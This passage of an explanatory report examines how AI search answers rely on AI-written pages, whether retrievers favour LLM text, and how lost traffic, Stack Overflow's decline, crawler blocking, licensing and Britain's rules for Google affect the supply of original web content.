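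Most of the AI-written pages came from sites that the services seldom cited. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Two-thirds of the sites with any AI-written pages had just one, so a blocklist of known sources would remove only a small share of these pages. Factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", would be easy to block and supplied 28 of them.

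Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the AI-written pages were accurate. Some were in a government archive of medical research, where AI may only have helped a scientist with the wording. The researchers also didn't run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so their study can't show whether AI answers rely on AI-written pages more than search results do. The closest comparisons are Graphite's 14% of articles in Google's results and He and Govindan's 13.6% of classified sites in Bing's. Allaham and Diakopoulos's 16% is about the same, given the different questions, dates and detectors, but well below the roughly one-third of English-only web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate contain AI text.

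Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, has received more attention than its share of citations justifies. The marketing firm Profound estimated that it made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* found that AI services cite Wikipedia about 70 times as often as Grokipedia. Google's AI Overviews cite Grokipedia especially rarely, and Ahrefs suggests this is because its pages rank low in ordinary search. If so, Google's ranking, when it works, can keep low-value pages out of AI answers as well as search results.

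### What happens when AI-written pages outnumber the rest

The audits capture a period when most cited pages were still written by people. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what might happen if that changed. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search systems, and prepared three sets of pages:

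- Original pages: the text of the top ten Google results for each question, 10,000 pages in all.
- Search-optimised pages: 20 pages per question, which a small, cheap language model wrote by combining some of the original pages. The researchers told it to act as a search specialist and gave it distinctive keywords from the originals.
- False pages: articles that a language model wrote without the originals, and then rewrote to replace correct facts with plausible wrong ones.

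The experiment began with the ten original pages for each question. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers added one search-optimised page, until 20 of the 30 pages were AI-written. After each round, a ranking program picked the ten best pages and a language model wrote an answer from them. The ranking program was either BM25, a long-established formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query, or a language model.

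| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When AI-written pages made up two-thirds of the set, the ranking programs gave them about eight of the top ten places, compared with about seven if the programs had picked at random. Yet the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

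The reason is that the AI-written pages were better sources for these questions. A language model checked each page against the known answer and judged 66.8% of the search-optimised AI pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. A page that combines several top results is more likely to include the right fact. A program that ranked correct pages higher would therefore also have filled the top ten with AI text, so the rising share of AI text is not evidence that ranking got worse.

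The experiment does show a loss of variety. Every search-optimised page was a mixture of the same ten originals, so ten such pages could look like ten independent sources while containing nothing the originals lacked. Ted Chiang's point about repackaging therefore applies to AI answers too. An error in one original could turn up on five pages and seem well confirmed. Measuring only whether answers are correct would miss this loss of variety. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) makes a similar point about real AI summaries, finding that two services can give similar answers while showing largely different websites.

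The simulation may also make AI filler look better than it is on the real web. All its search-optimised pages started from results that Google had already selected, and the originals stayed available throughout. A content farm that copies from other content farms would have worse source material.

In the second scenario, Yu and colleagues added the false pages instead. These made up as much as 24% of the top ten results with BM25, but the language model kept almost all of them out. Even with BM25, the model writing the answers hardly ever cited a false page, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. This is mildly reassuring, but the language model may have excluded the false pages for being less relevant rather than for being false, since they lacked the keywords and original material that had helped the search-optimised pages. Running a language model over every result also costs far more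 than BM25, which matters to a company that handles billions of searches a day.

Yu and colleagues call this process "retrieval collapse" to distinguish it from model collapse, in which a language model gets worse because its training data includes text from earlier models.

### Whether ranking software prefers AI text

AI-written pages would have a further advantage if their style led ranking software to place them higher. Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural retrievers tended to rank a passage rewritten by a language model above a person's passage with the same meaning. A neural retriever converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and finds the closest match, so it can identify a relevant passage that uses different words from the query.

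Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, got the same result with the same retrievers, then traced it to the retrievers' training. All had been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked the passages that answered each question. The retriever Contriever is also available without this training. On a set of scientific claims, Contriever without MS MARCO training ranked the relevant human passage first 27.7% of the time and the AI version first 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

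Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across many more systems. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, they tested 13 retrievers on 14 text collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance judgments favoured AI text in all 70 retriever-collection pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 61.

The preference for AI text varies across neural search models. Of the general-purpose models, which are trained on a wider mix of data, GTE favoured AI text on 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

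Huang and colleagues think the retrievers learn a shortcut. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more predictable and use slightly more specific words than other passages, and so does AI text, so a retriever that learns to score those features highly will score AI text highly too. But the evidence for these two features is weak. Each had only a tiny correlation with the retrievers' scores, and when Xion and Nejdl tested predictability directly, it was barely better than chance at picking out relevant passages. Other differences in style may matter more.

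Developers can reduce the preference. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages had similar styles, and by removing the part of a trained retriever's numbers that reflected the difference in style.

None of these experiments used Google's ranking system. The AI passages in Xion and Nejdl's tests also came from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and retrievers might treat text from newer models differently. In real search results, Graphite found that AI-written articles ranked lower on Google than human-written ones, and He and Govindan found almost no difference on Bing. If either search engine favors AI text, other factors, such as links from well-known sites, seem to outweigh that effect.

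## Whether lost traffic reduces the supply of original content

Search engines and AI answers both need people to keep writing original pages. A language model can merge ten vacuum cleaner reviews into one, but people have to test the vacuum cleaners first. If revenue from visits pays for that work, fewer visits should eventually mean less of it. Economists who have modelled this disagree about whether supply falls. Much of the evidence comes from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Contributors to both sites are unpaid, so this evidence is an imperfect guide to what happens at a newspaper.

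### A model in which the best publishers leave first

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, treats the pages open to crawlers as a shared resource, much like a fishery. An answer engine takes value from these pages without paying for their upkeep. Each publisher decides whether to let the engine's crawler in, and stays open if

*r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ*

The left side is the publisher's income from staying open and the right side is its income from shutting the crawler out.

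- θ (theta) is the publisher's quality, from 0 to 1.
- e is the extraction rate, the share of a page's value that the answer engine keeps without returning a visit.
- r is what search visits earn per unit of quality when the engine keeps nothing.
- ω (omega) is what the alternatives, such as subscriptions and licences, earn per unit of quality.
- κ (kappa) is the fixed cost of shutting the crawler out, which is the same for every publisher.

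Suppose that r is 1, ω is 0.6, κ is 0.2, and publishers are spread evenly across the quality scale. When e is 0.8, a publisher of quality 0.9 earns 0.18 by staying open and 0.34 by leaving, so it leaves. One of quality 0.4 earns 0.08 by staying and 0.04 by leaving, so it stays. Publishers with quality above 0.5 leave, which lowers the average quality of the open publishers from 0.5 to 0.25.

No publisher leaves until e reaches 0.6. The alternatives pay more per unit of quality once e passes 0.4, but at first the difference is too small to cover the fixed cost. A long period without departures is therefore weak evidence that publishers are satisfied.

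In the model, extraction damages the open web in three ways. The web loses its best publishers, and the remaining ones have less money for new content. Extraction also pushes them towards content that dates quickly, such as live data, because an answer engine can most easily replace pages that stay useful for years.

Peyronnet combines these effects in an equation for the volume of usable content, N:

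*change in N = nN(1 − N/K) − λN*

The renewal rate, n, is the open publishers' search income multiplied by their productivity, π (pi), which converts income into content. K is the most content the web can support, given limits such as readers' attention. The depreciation rate, λ (lambda), is the share of the content's value lost each year.

The volume settles at a stable level if n is larger than λ, but shrinks towards zero if n is smaller, because content then loses value faster than publishers can replace it. The extinction threshold is the extraction rate at which n equals λ. It is about 0.68 in the example, where π is 1 and λ is 0.05 + 0.05e.

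| Extraction rate | Publishers still open | Their average quality | Renewal rate | Depreciation rate | Long-run volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 90% of capacity |
| 0.4 | All | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.070 | 77% |
| 0.6 | All | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 60% |
| 0.65 | Quality up to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 26% |
| 0.8 | Quality up to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.090 | None |

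The volume of content on the open web falls gradually until publishers begin to leave, then very quickly. At an extraction rate of 0.8, an open web that started at 90% of capacity would lose half its content in under nine years.

A company that runs an answer engine has a reason to prevent this, because it needs the pages too. In the example, even a company that cared only about today's answers would stop at 0.6, because its answers get worse once the best publishers leave. Competition removes much of that restraint, since each company gets the full benefit of taking more and bears only part of the damage. Peyronnet proves that far-sighted companies move closer to the threshold as their number grows, and that short-sighted companies will take everything if there are enough of them. Companies could not detect the danger by measuring users' satisfaction, because in the model users always prefer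 more extraction from the pages that exist today.

### What the extinction threshold depends on

Nobody has measured e, which includes value that a publisher loses in other ways as well as through lost clicks. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a loss of about 5% at Wikipedia, and Agarwal and Sen found a loss of 38% on searches with an AI Overview. Both are well below 0.6, but the thresholds in the example come from invented numbers, so this comparison doesn't show that the web is safe. A single rate for all publishers also hides differences between them, since a how-to site may lose most of its visits while a local newspaper loses few.

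The prediction of extinction rather than decline depends heavily on the assumption that the amount of new content is proportional to the amount that already exists. This makes sense for fish, because they reproduce, but a reporter can write about a council meeting however few other articles there are. If the flow of new content depended only on income, the open web would shrink as e rose but would not disappear while publishers still earned anything from it.

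Peyronnet leaves out money from direct visits, newsletters and donations because a publisher receives it whether or not it blocks the crawler. That is reasonable for the decision to leave, but the money can still pay for new pages. If it added 0.10 to the renewal rate in the example, a fifth of what search income provides when e is zero, the open web would survive at every extraction rate below 1. At a rate of 0.8, it would settle at 28% of capacity instead of vanishing.

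A publisher can also leave the open web without stopping work. A newspaper that blocks crawlers and sells subscriptions still produces journalism, although fewer people can find it. If publishers in the example had no way to leave, the threshold would rise from 0.68 to about 0.82. Much of the damage is therefore a loss of content that crawlers can reach, and the model offers little evidence about how much publishers write after they leave.

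Whether the best sites leave the open web first depends on whether they can make money from their quality. Peyronnet cites research showing that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. If popular sites tend to be better, this fits the prediction that the best leave first. But an excellent blog about repairing old radios may have no realistic way to charge its readers.

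The third channel has the least support. Peyronnet assumes that content goes out of date faster as extraction rises, but doesn't derive this from publishers' choices. The model also applies the faster rate to existing pages, even though an old article on the causes of the First World War doesn't become less useful when its publisher switches to live sports scores.

AI could also make writers more productive, which would raise π. In the example, doubling π raises the threshold only from 0.68 to 0.74, because the best publishers are leaving by then. Higher productivity would make up for their loss only if it added usable content, and much of the growth in AI-written pages may not do so.

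### When false information becomes cheap

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models newspapers, broadcasters, educational sites and other producers that earn money from visits and can choose between true and false content. In the model, AI takes visits from these producers, makes information easier to process and pass on, lowers the cost of producing false content, and changes how well readers can judge what they read.

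When all content is true, the amount of new information depends on

*share of reading time spent with producers × value of new information ÷ cost of producing it*

The rest of the reading time goes to AI services and platforms. In the model, if their share rises and nothing else changes, producers always supply less. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet give no estimates, but with the values they chose to draw their graphs, raising that share from 20% to 40% cuts the long-run stock of information by about a fifth. Above roughly 50%, the only stable level of that stock is zero.

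The collapse happens because the value and cost of new information depend on what people already know. Producing information is very expensive when there is little to build on, so a temporary shock can do permanent damage if it reduces the stock of knowledge too far for producers to rebuild it.

Better technology lowers the cost of research, but it also spreads discoveries so fast that being first is worth less. Readers immediately gain easier access to existing content, but the supply may shrink over the following years. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that readers could end up knowing either more or less than before.

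People who don't trust an AI answer visit the source, so AI's mistakes currently protect some of producers' traffic. That protection weakens as answers improve, so on this account an accurate answer engine is a greater threat to the supply of information than an unreliable one.

False content appears when it is cheap enough and enough readers can't recognise it. If both kinds of reader value new information equally, the condition for an entirely truthful market simplifies to

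*share of readers who can spot false content + cost of false content relative to true content > 1*

Suppose 70% of readers can spot a false article, and a false article costs half as much to produce as a true one. Adding 0.7 and 0.5 gives 1.2, and nobody publishes false articles. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter of a true article's, the total falls to 0.95. If reading time responds to the amount of new content as strongly as Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume in their graphs, 40% of new content would then be false. At a tenth of the cost of a true article, 93% would be false.

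Such large swings are a reason to treat the model's results with caution. Producers in the model have no reputation and no subscribers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet mention field evidence that worry about AI misinformation increases demand for the most trusted news sources. They also assume, without measuring it, that AI makes false content harder to spot overall. The fact-checks by Dolezal and colleagues found no clear rise in false claims.

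Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, points out that without calibrated simulations, readers can't tell how large the effects might be or which matter most. Li also asks for a threshold that separates cases where AI expands readership from those where it takes business from producers. The simple truthful case provides one. If the share of time spent with producers falls from 80% to 60%, the value of new information divided by its cost must rise by a third to keep supply unchanged, and nobody knows whether AI has raised it by that much.

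Li also wants a clearer distinction between news and other knowledge. Grants and patents pay for much scientific research, so a fall in website visits threatens it less than it threatens news.

### A model in which people answer harder questions

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for sites that rely on volunteers. In its model, which is based on Stack Overflow, a contributor who sees a question can answer it or wait for someone else to. Everyone benefits from a public answer, but only the person who writes it puts in the effort, so people leave questions to others.

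AI changes this choice by answering the easy questions. The next person who sees one of the remaining questions is less likely to answer it, so contributors have less reason to wait for someone else to do so. As a result, they take on harder questions than before.

Suppose the personal burden of answering a question varies evenly between 0 and 1, an answer is worth 1 to each contributor, and each delay takes away a tenth of that value. Suppose also that the boost to a contributor's reputation just covers the basic effort any answer requires. Without AI, people answer when their burden is below 0.28. If AI handles everything below 0.20, people answer up to 0.38, so people and AI together cover a wider range than people did alone.

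But in the model, a contributor who sees a question has a 28% chance of answering it without AI and an 18% chance with AI, when contributors answer only at costs between 0.20 and 0.38. The model predicts a wider range of answers but fewer human ones. Whether this supply is healthy depends on whether the AI answers are good and whether other people can find them.

Gans notes two ways the result could fail. A site funded by adverts may lose so many visits that it can't cover its fixed costs. Contributors may also lose interest if fewer people are there to reward them, or if they resent supplying free training data to companies.

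Models of direct competition between people and AI also give mixed results. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds that human and AI-generated content can coexist in a stable balance. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) finds that people eventually stop producing content on subjects where old content stays as useful as new. By that logic, people would stop writing basic cooking instructions but continue to report on elections.

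*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI models improve, writers rely on them more and their work becomes more alike. AI companies then have less varied material to train on, even if people keep publishing as much as before. The similarity Dolezal and colleagues found among AI-written pages fits this argument only loosely.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

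Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the counts below from the site's public data.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% before ChatGPT arrived, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* warns against blaming AI for the whole decline. The data leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

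A comparison with similar sites gives better evidence that ChatGPT was a cause. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was expected to be a poorer substitute. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the others in the first months after ChatGPT's release. AI has since become much better at programming, and a fall of 99% would be hard to explain any other way.

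Stack Overflow lost questions because people asked ChatGPT instead, not because lost traffic cut off an author's income. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to sort a list doesn't post the question, so nobody writes a public answer. Stack Overflow would have lost those questions even if advertisers had paid it the same as before.

### Whether the lost questions were valuable

Searchers have lost little if the only questions programmers stopped asking were ones the site had already answered many times. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* with 54,600 questions about Python programming posted between November 2020 and November 2025. They used a language model to sort the questions by difficulty, after checking it against questions whose difficulty four trained people had agreed on.

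Basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where AI models had plenty of examples to learn from. Questions about OpenAI's own programming tools, which hardly existed before, took a growing share. People evidently still went to the site for help with new and difficult things.

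Although the share of advanced questions has risen, their number appears to have fallen. If the Python percentages apply to the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, and basic ones fell from about 36,500 to 280. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller overall fall, of about 80% against the earlier trend across 30 programming languages, but even that would leave about 28% fewer advanced questions. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were advanced, there would be 94% fewer advanced questions than when ChatGPT launched.

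User votes also suggest that the posts lost to AI in the first months were about as good as those that remained. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reasoned that if mainly poor questions had disappeared, the remaining posts should have received better votes, but the votes stayed about the same.

Researchers disagree about which users are leaving online communities. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active. But Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing faster, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be true at different times if beginners stopped asking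 questions first and experts then had little left to answer.

So the contributions lost at first were mostly routine, but later losses included valuable ones. This only partly supports Gans's model. The remaining questions did become harder, as the model implies, but people did not take on more hard questions than before. The model also covers the case where AI can answer everything people would have answered. Human contributions then stop, but users are still better off. Much of programming may now fit this case.

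Even then, other people lose access to the answer. Vincent and Pham argue in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* that programmers may be producing more knowledge than ever, but that it now goes to AI companies. When someone fixes a fault with an AI agent, the record of what worked may end up on the company's servers. Other users can still benefit if a later model learns from it. But a search engine can't find it, and the company can raise its prices or withdraw the service.

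In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community says that people who predict the site's death mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. The archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and PPC Land notes that counts of new questions don't measure how many people read it. But the archive will become less useful as programming tools change, because fewer than a thousand new questions a month can't keep it up to date.

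### Readers and editors at Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a closer test of whether losing visits reduces contributions, because its editors start out as readers. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research linking the number of readers to the number of contributors. Nobody has yet found a clear fall in editing.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,206 popular Wikipedia articles created since January 2020. It measures how similar each one is to an article written under the same title by GPT-3.5, the model behind most ChatGPT use in 2023. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost the most readers.

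Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones got about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the comparison with dissimilar articles. They also got about seven fewer edits a month, though the 95% range runs from 14 fewer to no change. The study found no clear effect on edits to articles more than ten months old.

Activity on the similar articles hardly changed after ChatGPT's launch, so the gap opened mainly because activity on the dissimilar ones rose. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the dissimilar group probably included many articles about recent events. Big news stories in 2023 could have brought readers and editors to those articles even without ChatGPT.

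*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared six language editions of Wikipedia from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it was not. Visits rose in both groups, but generally by less where ChatGPT was available. Editing did not drop significantly.

Editing on English Wikipedia was declining long before ChatGPT launched. Reeves and colleagues found that article edits had fallen by about 55% from their peak in around 2007, and the number of article editors by 69%. Work on rules and policies dropped by a further 22% relative to article edits when ChatGPT launched, but the long-term trend did not change. Because the study used article editing as its baseline, it can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article editing too.

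The effect of AI Overviews on editing may be too small to detect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite industry estimates that 70% to 80% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search, so a 5% loss of search visits is about 4% of all visits. If the number of editors fell in proportion, the drop would be hard to notice within a decline that has lasted almost 20 years. The drop could also take years to appear, since editors who already know the site don't need Google to find it.

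### Publishers that depend on visits

Neither site shows whether publishers who pay their writers produce less original content when they lose traffic. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that many producers of information have closed or shrunk in recent years, but they do not count how much those producers used to publish. The job cuts at People Inc. and Ziff Davis make a fall in output plausible, although those companies had other reasons to cut costs.

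He and Govindan's records of websites that appeared in Bing give a rough idea of output. After ChatGPT's launch, the typical site without much AI text published more slowly, while sites that switched to AI published faster. This is consistent with human writers giving up and AI users taking their place, but websites often publish more slowly as they age, and the archive may have collected their pages less often. He and Govindan also did not compare sites that lost many visits with sites that lost few, so their figures can't connect the slowdown to traffic.

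Following the same publishers over time would be more convincing, especially if some had lost far more search visits than others for reasons unrelated to their finances. Even then, counting all articles could be misleading, because a newspaper that dismisses a third of its reporters can use AI to publish as many articles as before with less original reporting. A better measure would be the number of articles containing an interview, a document or an observation that had not appeared anywhere else.

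## Blocking, licensing and regulation as replacements for lost traffic

A publisher that loses search visits can try to win them back or find another way to earn money from its pages. Its options depend on who runs the crawler. It can block OpenAI's crawlers and stay in Google's results, but Google uses the same crawler for search results and AI answers, so blocking it affects both.

| Choice | Visits | Income | Control over content |
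|---|---|---|---|
| Stay open to every crawler | Keeps ordinary links and links inside AI answers | No payment for AI use | None |
| Block AI companies' crawlers | Loses most links from those companies' chatbots | No direct gain, but a stronger position in licence talks | Partial, because copies may exist elsewhere |
| Leave Google's AI answers but stay in search | Keeps ordinary links, loses links inside AI answers | Usually falls a little | Covers the publisher's own pages only |
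| License content | No change unless the contract promises links | Rises by the fee | Depends on the contract |
| Charge per crawl | No change if the crawler pays | Rises by the fee for each page fetched | Can refuse crawlers that don't pay |

### Why blocking AI crawlers doesn't affect AI Overviews

A site can keep its pages out of ChatGPT by disallowing OpenAI's crawlers in its robots.txt file. The file is a request, so this works only if the crawlers comply.

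Google offers a similar setting called Google-Extended. A site that blocks it in robots.txt stops Google from training future Gemini models on its pages and stops Gemini from citing them. But as Grossman and colleagues explain, AI Overviews can still use the pages because they draw on what Google has collected for search.

Before June 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only by giving something up in ordinary search. It could block Google's search crawler and drop out of the results altogether, or it could limit the text Google could preview. Preview limits apply to Overviews too, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. But a strict limit also removes the description under the site's ordinary link, which gives people less reason to click.

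In June 2026, Google announced a switch in Search Console, its service for website owners, that lets sites opt out of its AI search features while staying in ordinary search results. Every site is included in the AI features by default. Sites that opt out get no visits or impressions from AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Overviews in Discover. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that the choice will not be a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes a gradual release to a subset of owners. The release began in Britain, and owners in the United States have since reported seeing the switch, according to Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*.

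Agarwal and Sen point out a risk that Google's promise may not cover. If appearing in Overviews improves a site's ordinary ranking over time, a site that opts out could slowly lose its position even though Google never uses the opt-out itself as a ranking signal.

Publishers also need to know what they would lose by leaving AI features. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports of how often a site appears in these features. These counts don't measure how many readers came from those appearances.

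### What happens to sites that block

Popular websites block AI crawlers more often than others do, and Peyronnet cites evidence that blocking is most common among high-quality media. Peyronnet also cites a finding that large publishers that block AI crawlers get less traffic than they would if they didn't.

It isn't obvious why publishers that block AI crawlers would lose much traffic. Chatbots supplied under 1% of page views at Chartbeat's publishers, so losing every chatbot referral would barely reduce the total. If a site's traffic count includes automated visits, some of the loss may be visits by the crawlers themselves. Publishers also choose whether and when to block, and those that do may already have been losing readers for other reasons.

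Grossman and colleagues found another possible cause when they compared the sources of Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both the ordinary results and the Overviews. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, so Google evidently respected the setting.

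Sites that blocked Google-Extended were less likely to be cited in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even though Overviews could still use their pages. The gap remained after researchers compared sources for the same query and allowed for each site's popularity and subject. This doesn't prove that blocking reduced citations, because sites that block may share other features, such as paywalls. Still, a cautious publisher has reason to hesitate, since blocking may reduce its links in AI Overviews, which the setting isn't supposed to affect.

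### Why one site's opt-out changes little

A site that opts out of AI Overviews removes its own text from the answer. Google can still build an answer from other sites' pages and show it above the site's link, so the site can lose the same clicks.

Suppose 1,000 people a month search for how to get candle wax out of a carpet. Without an Overview, 300 of them visit site A and 200 visit site B. An Overview removes 40% of those visits, and the links inside it bring 30 visits, split equally among the sites it cites. These numbers are invented, but the 30 visits make up a share of clicks close to the 8% that such links received in Agarwal and Sen's data.

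| Who opts out | Visits to site A | Visits to site B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 195 | 135 |
| Only A | 180 | 150 |
| Only B | 210 | 120 |
| Both, and no other site has the answer | 300 | 200 |
| Both, but a third site has the answer | 180 | 120 |

If only A leaves, it loses 15 visits to B. If no other site had the answer, A would gain by leaving after B, because the Overview would disappear and A would get 300 visits instead of 210. Neither would want to leave first, so each would have to trust the other to follow. When a third site has the answer, neither A nor B gains by leaving, whatever the other does.

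The third site could be an AI-written page that paraphrases site A. Opting out is therefore less effective when articles are easy to reword, because a publisher can withdraw its own article but not every paraphrase of it. Google's model may also have learned the answer in training, in which case it can respond without using any page.

Publishers with information nobody else has are in a better position. If a local newspaper has the only report of a council meeting, an Overview can't easily replace it with another source. Research cited by Peyronnet fits this pattern. When major publishers opted out, AI answers got worse on specialised subjects but not on general knowledge. The absence of such publishers would also hurt users most, which is the danger in Peyronnet's model of the best publishers leaving first.

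Agarwal and Sen write that a publisher is unlikely to receive any traffic when an Overview appears, whether it opts in or out. Their own experiment doesn't support this, because people still clicked when an Overview appeared, mostly on ordinary links, which a site keeps if it opts out. Their main point still holds, since opting out doesn't bring back the clicks lost to the Overview.

### Licences and payment per crawl

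A licence can replace lost income without bringing back readers. In the earlier illustration, a how-to site lost $4,800 a month in advertising, so a licence worth that much would cover the loss. The newspaper with the same number of visits would eventually need $16,800, because it also lost people who would have subscribed.

Few companies publish figures that allow licensing income to be compared with losses elsewhere. At People Inc., licensing income grew by $17 million, which more than covered a fall of about $11 million in other digital income. But some of the licensing money came from companies other than AI companies, and some of the fall had causes other than AI, so these figures don't show that AI companies paid for the losses they caused.

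Google has also started paying some publishers. Abu-Fadel reports that about 400 take part in its News AI licensing pilot, including The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. Abu-Fadel also mentions reports that Google is separately testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. No terms are public for that test, so nobody outside it can compare the payments with the visits those publishers lost.

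Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get most of the licensing money, since small ones lack bargaining power. An AI company gains little from a contract with one hobby site, and negotiating it may cost more than the content is worth. Yet small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Licences can also make a publisher dependent on the company that took its readers. Agarwal and Sen suggest this risk might explain why Reddit has hesitated to renew its licensing deal with Google.

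Charging per crawl could bring payments to smaller sites because it doesn't require negotiating a contract. The site sets a price, and software blocks any crawler that doesn't pay. The right price depends on how often the AI company reuses each fetched page. Suppose a page supports 100 AI answers, which together replace 40 visits worth 2.4 cents each. If the crawler fetches the page once and stores it, the site has to charge 96 cents to cover its loss. If it fetches the page again for every answer, about 1 cent per fetch is enough. A site that doesn't know whether the company stores pages can easily charge a hundredth of what it needs to cover its loss.

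The method also works only if a site can refuse a crawler without losing much. A site loses little by refusing a crawler that serves only a chatbot, but if it refuses Google's search crawler, it drops out of Google Search.

Another proposal is to pay sites each time an AI answer cites them. Agarwal and Sen call this a possible intermediate remedy, but say it would not replace the direct relationship with readers that brings subscriptions. It would also send some of the money to the wrong sites, because many of the websites that Overviews cite don't appear on the first page of ordinary results and so had few clicks to lose. A top-ranked site that the Overview pushed down but didn't cite would get nothing.

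### What Britain requires of Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google behaves. In June 2026, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its generative AI. Google announced its opt-out switch the same day.

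The order covers both training, in which a model learns from a page's text, and grounding, in which it uses the page as a source for a particular answer. The order bars Google from ranking or displaying a site differently in ordinary search because the site opted out. Most of the order was due to take effect on 3 December 2026.

By March 2027, Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding. A newspaper could then keep its restaurant reviews out of AI answers and leave its breaking news in. Google objected that it would have to recrawl pages constantly, but the CMA saw no evidence of that, and Google later confirmed it could build the control in nine months.

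The order leaves some gaps. Publishers can't accept AI Overviews while refusing AI Mode, although some told the CMA they might feel forced to accept both because they can't risk being missing from Overviews. The CMA decided more settings would make the controls too complicated. Google doesn't have to remove text from models already trained on it, and it may still use withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets.

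Many publishers had asked for a stronger rule requiring Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves instead of relying on Google to respect a setting. The CMA concluded that this would be about as effective as the controls but less proportionate, given the costs Google described. Someone would have to check Google's compliance under either method, since even with separate crawlers Google could pass pages from its search crawler to its AI systems internally.

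The order does not require Google to pay publishers. The CMA argues that publishers who can refuse will be able to bargain for better terms. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? doubted that this would be enough and asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that a European copyright directive had already given publishers the right to refuse or charge a fee, and that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined it. Germany's experience with Google News also suggests that Google has the stronger position, because the publishers that lost visits were mainly those that refused.

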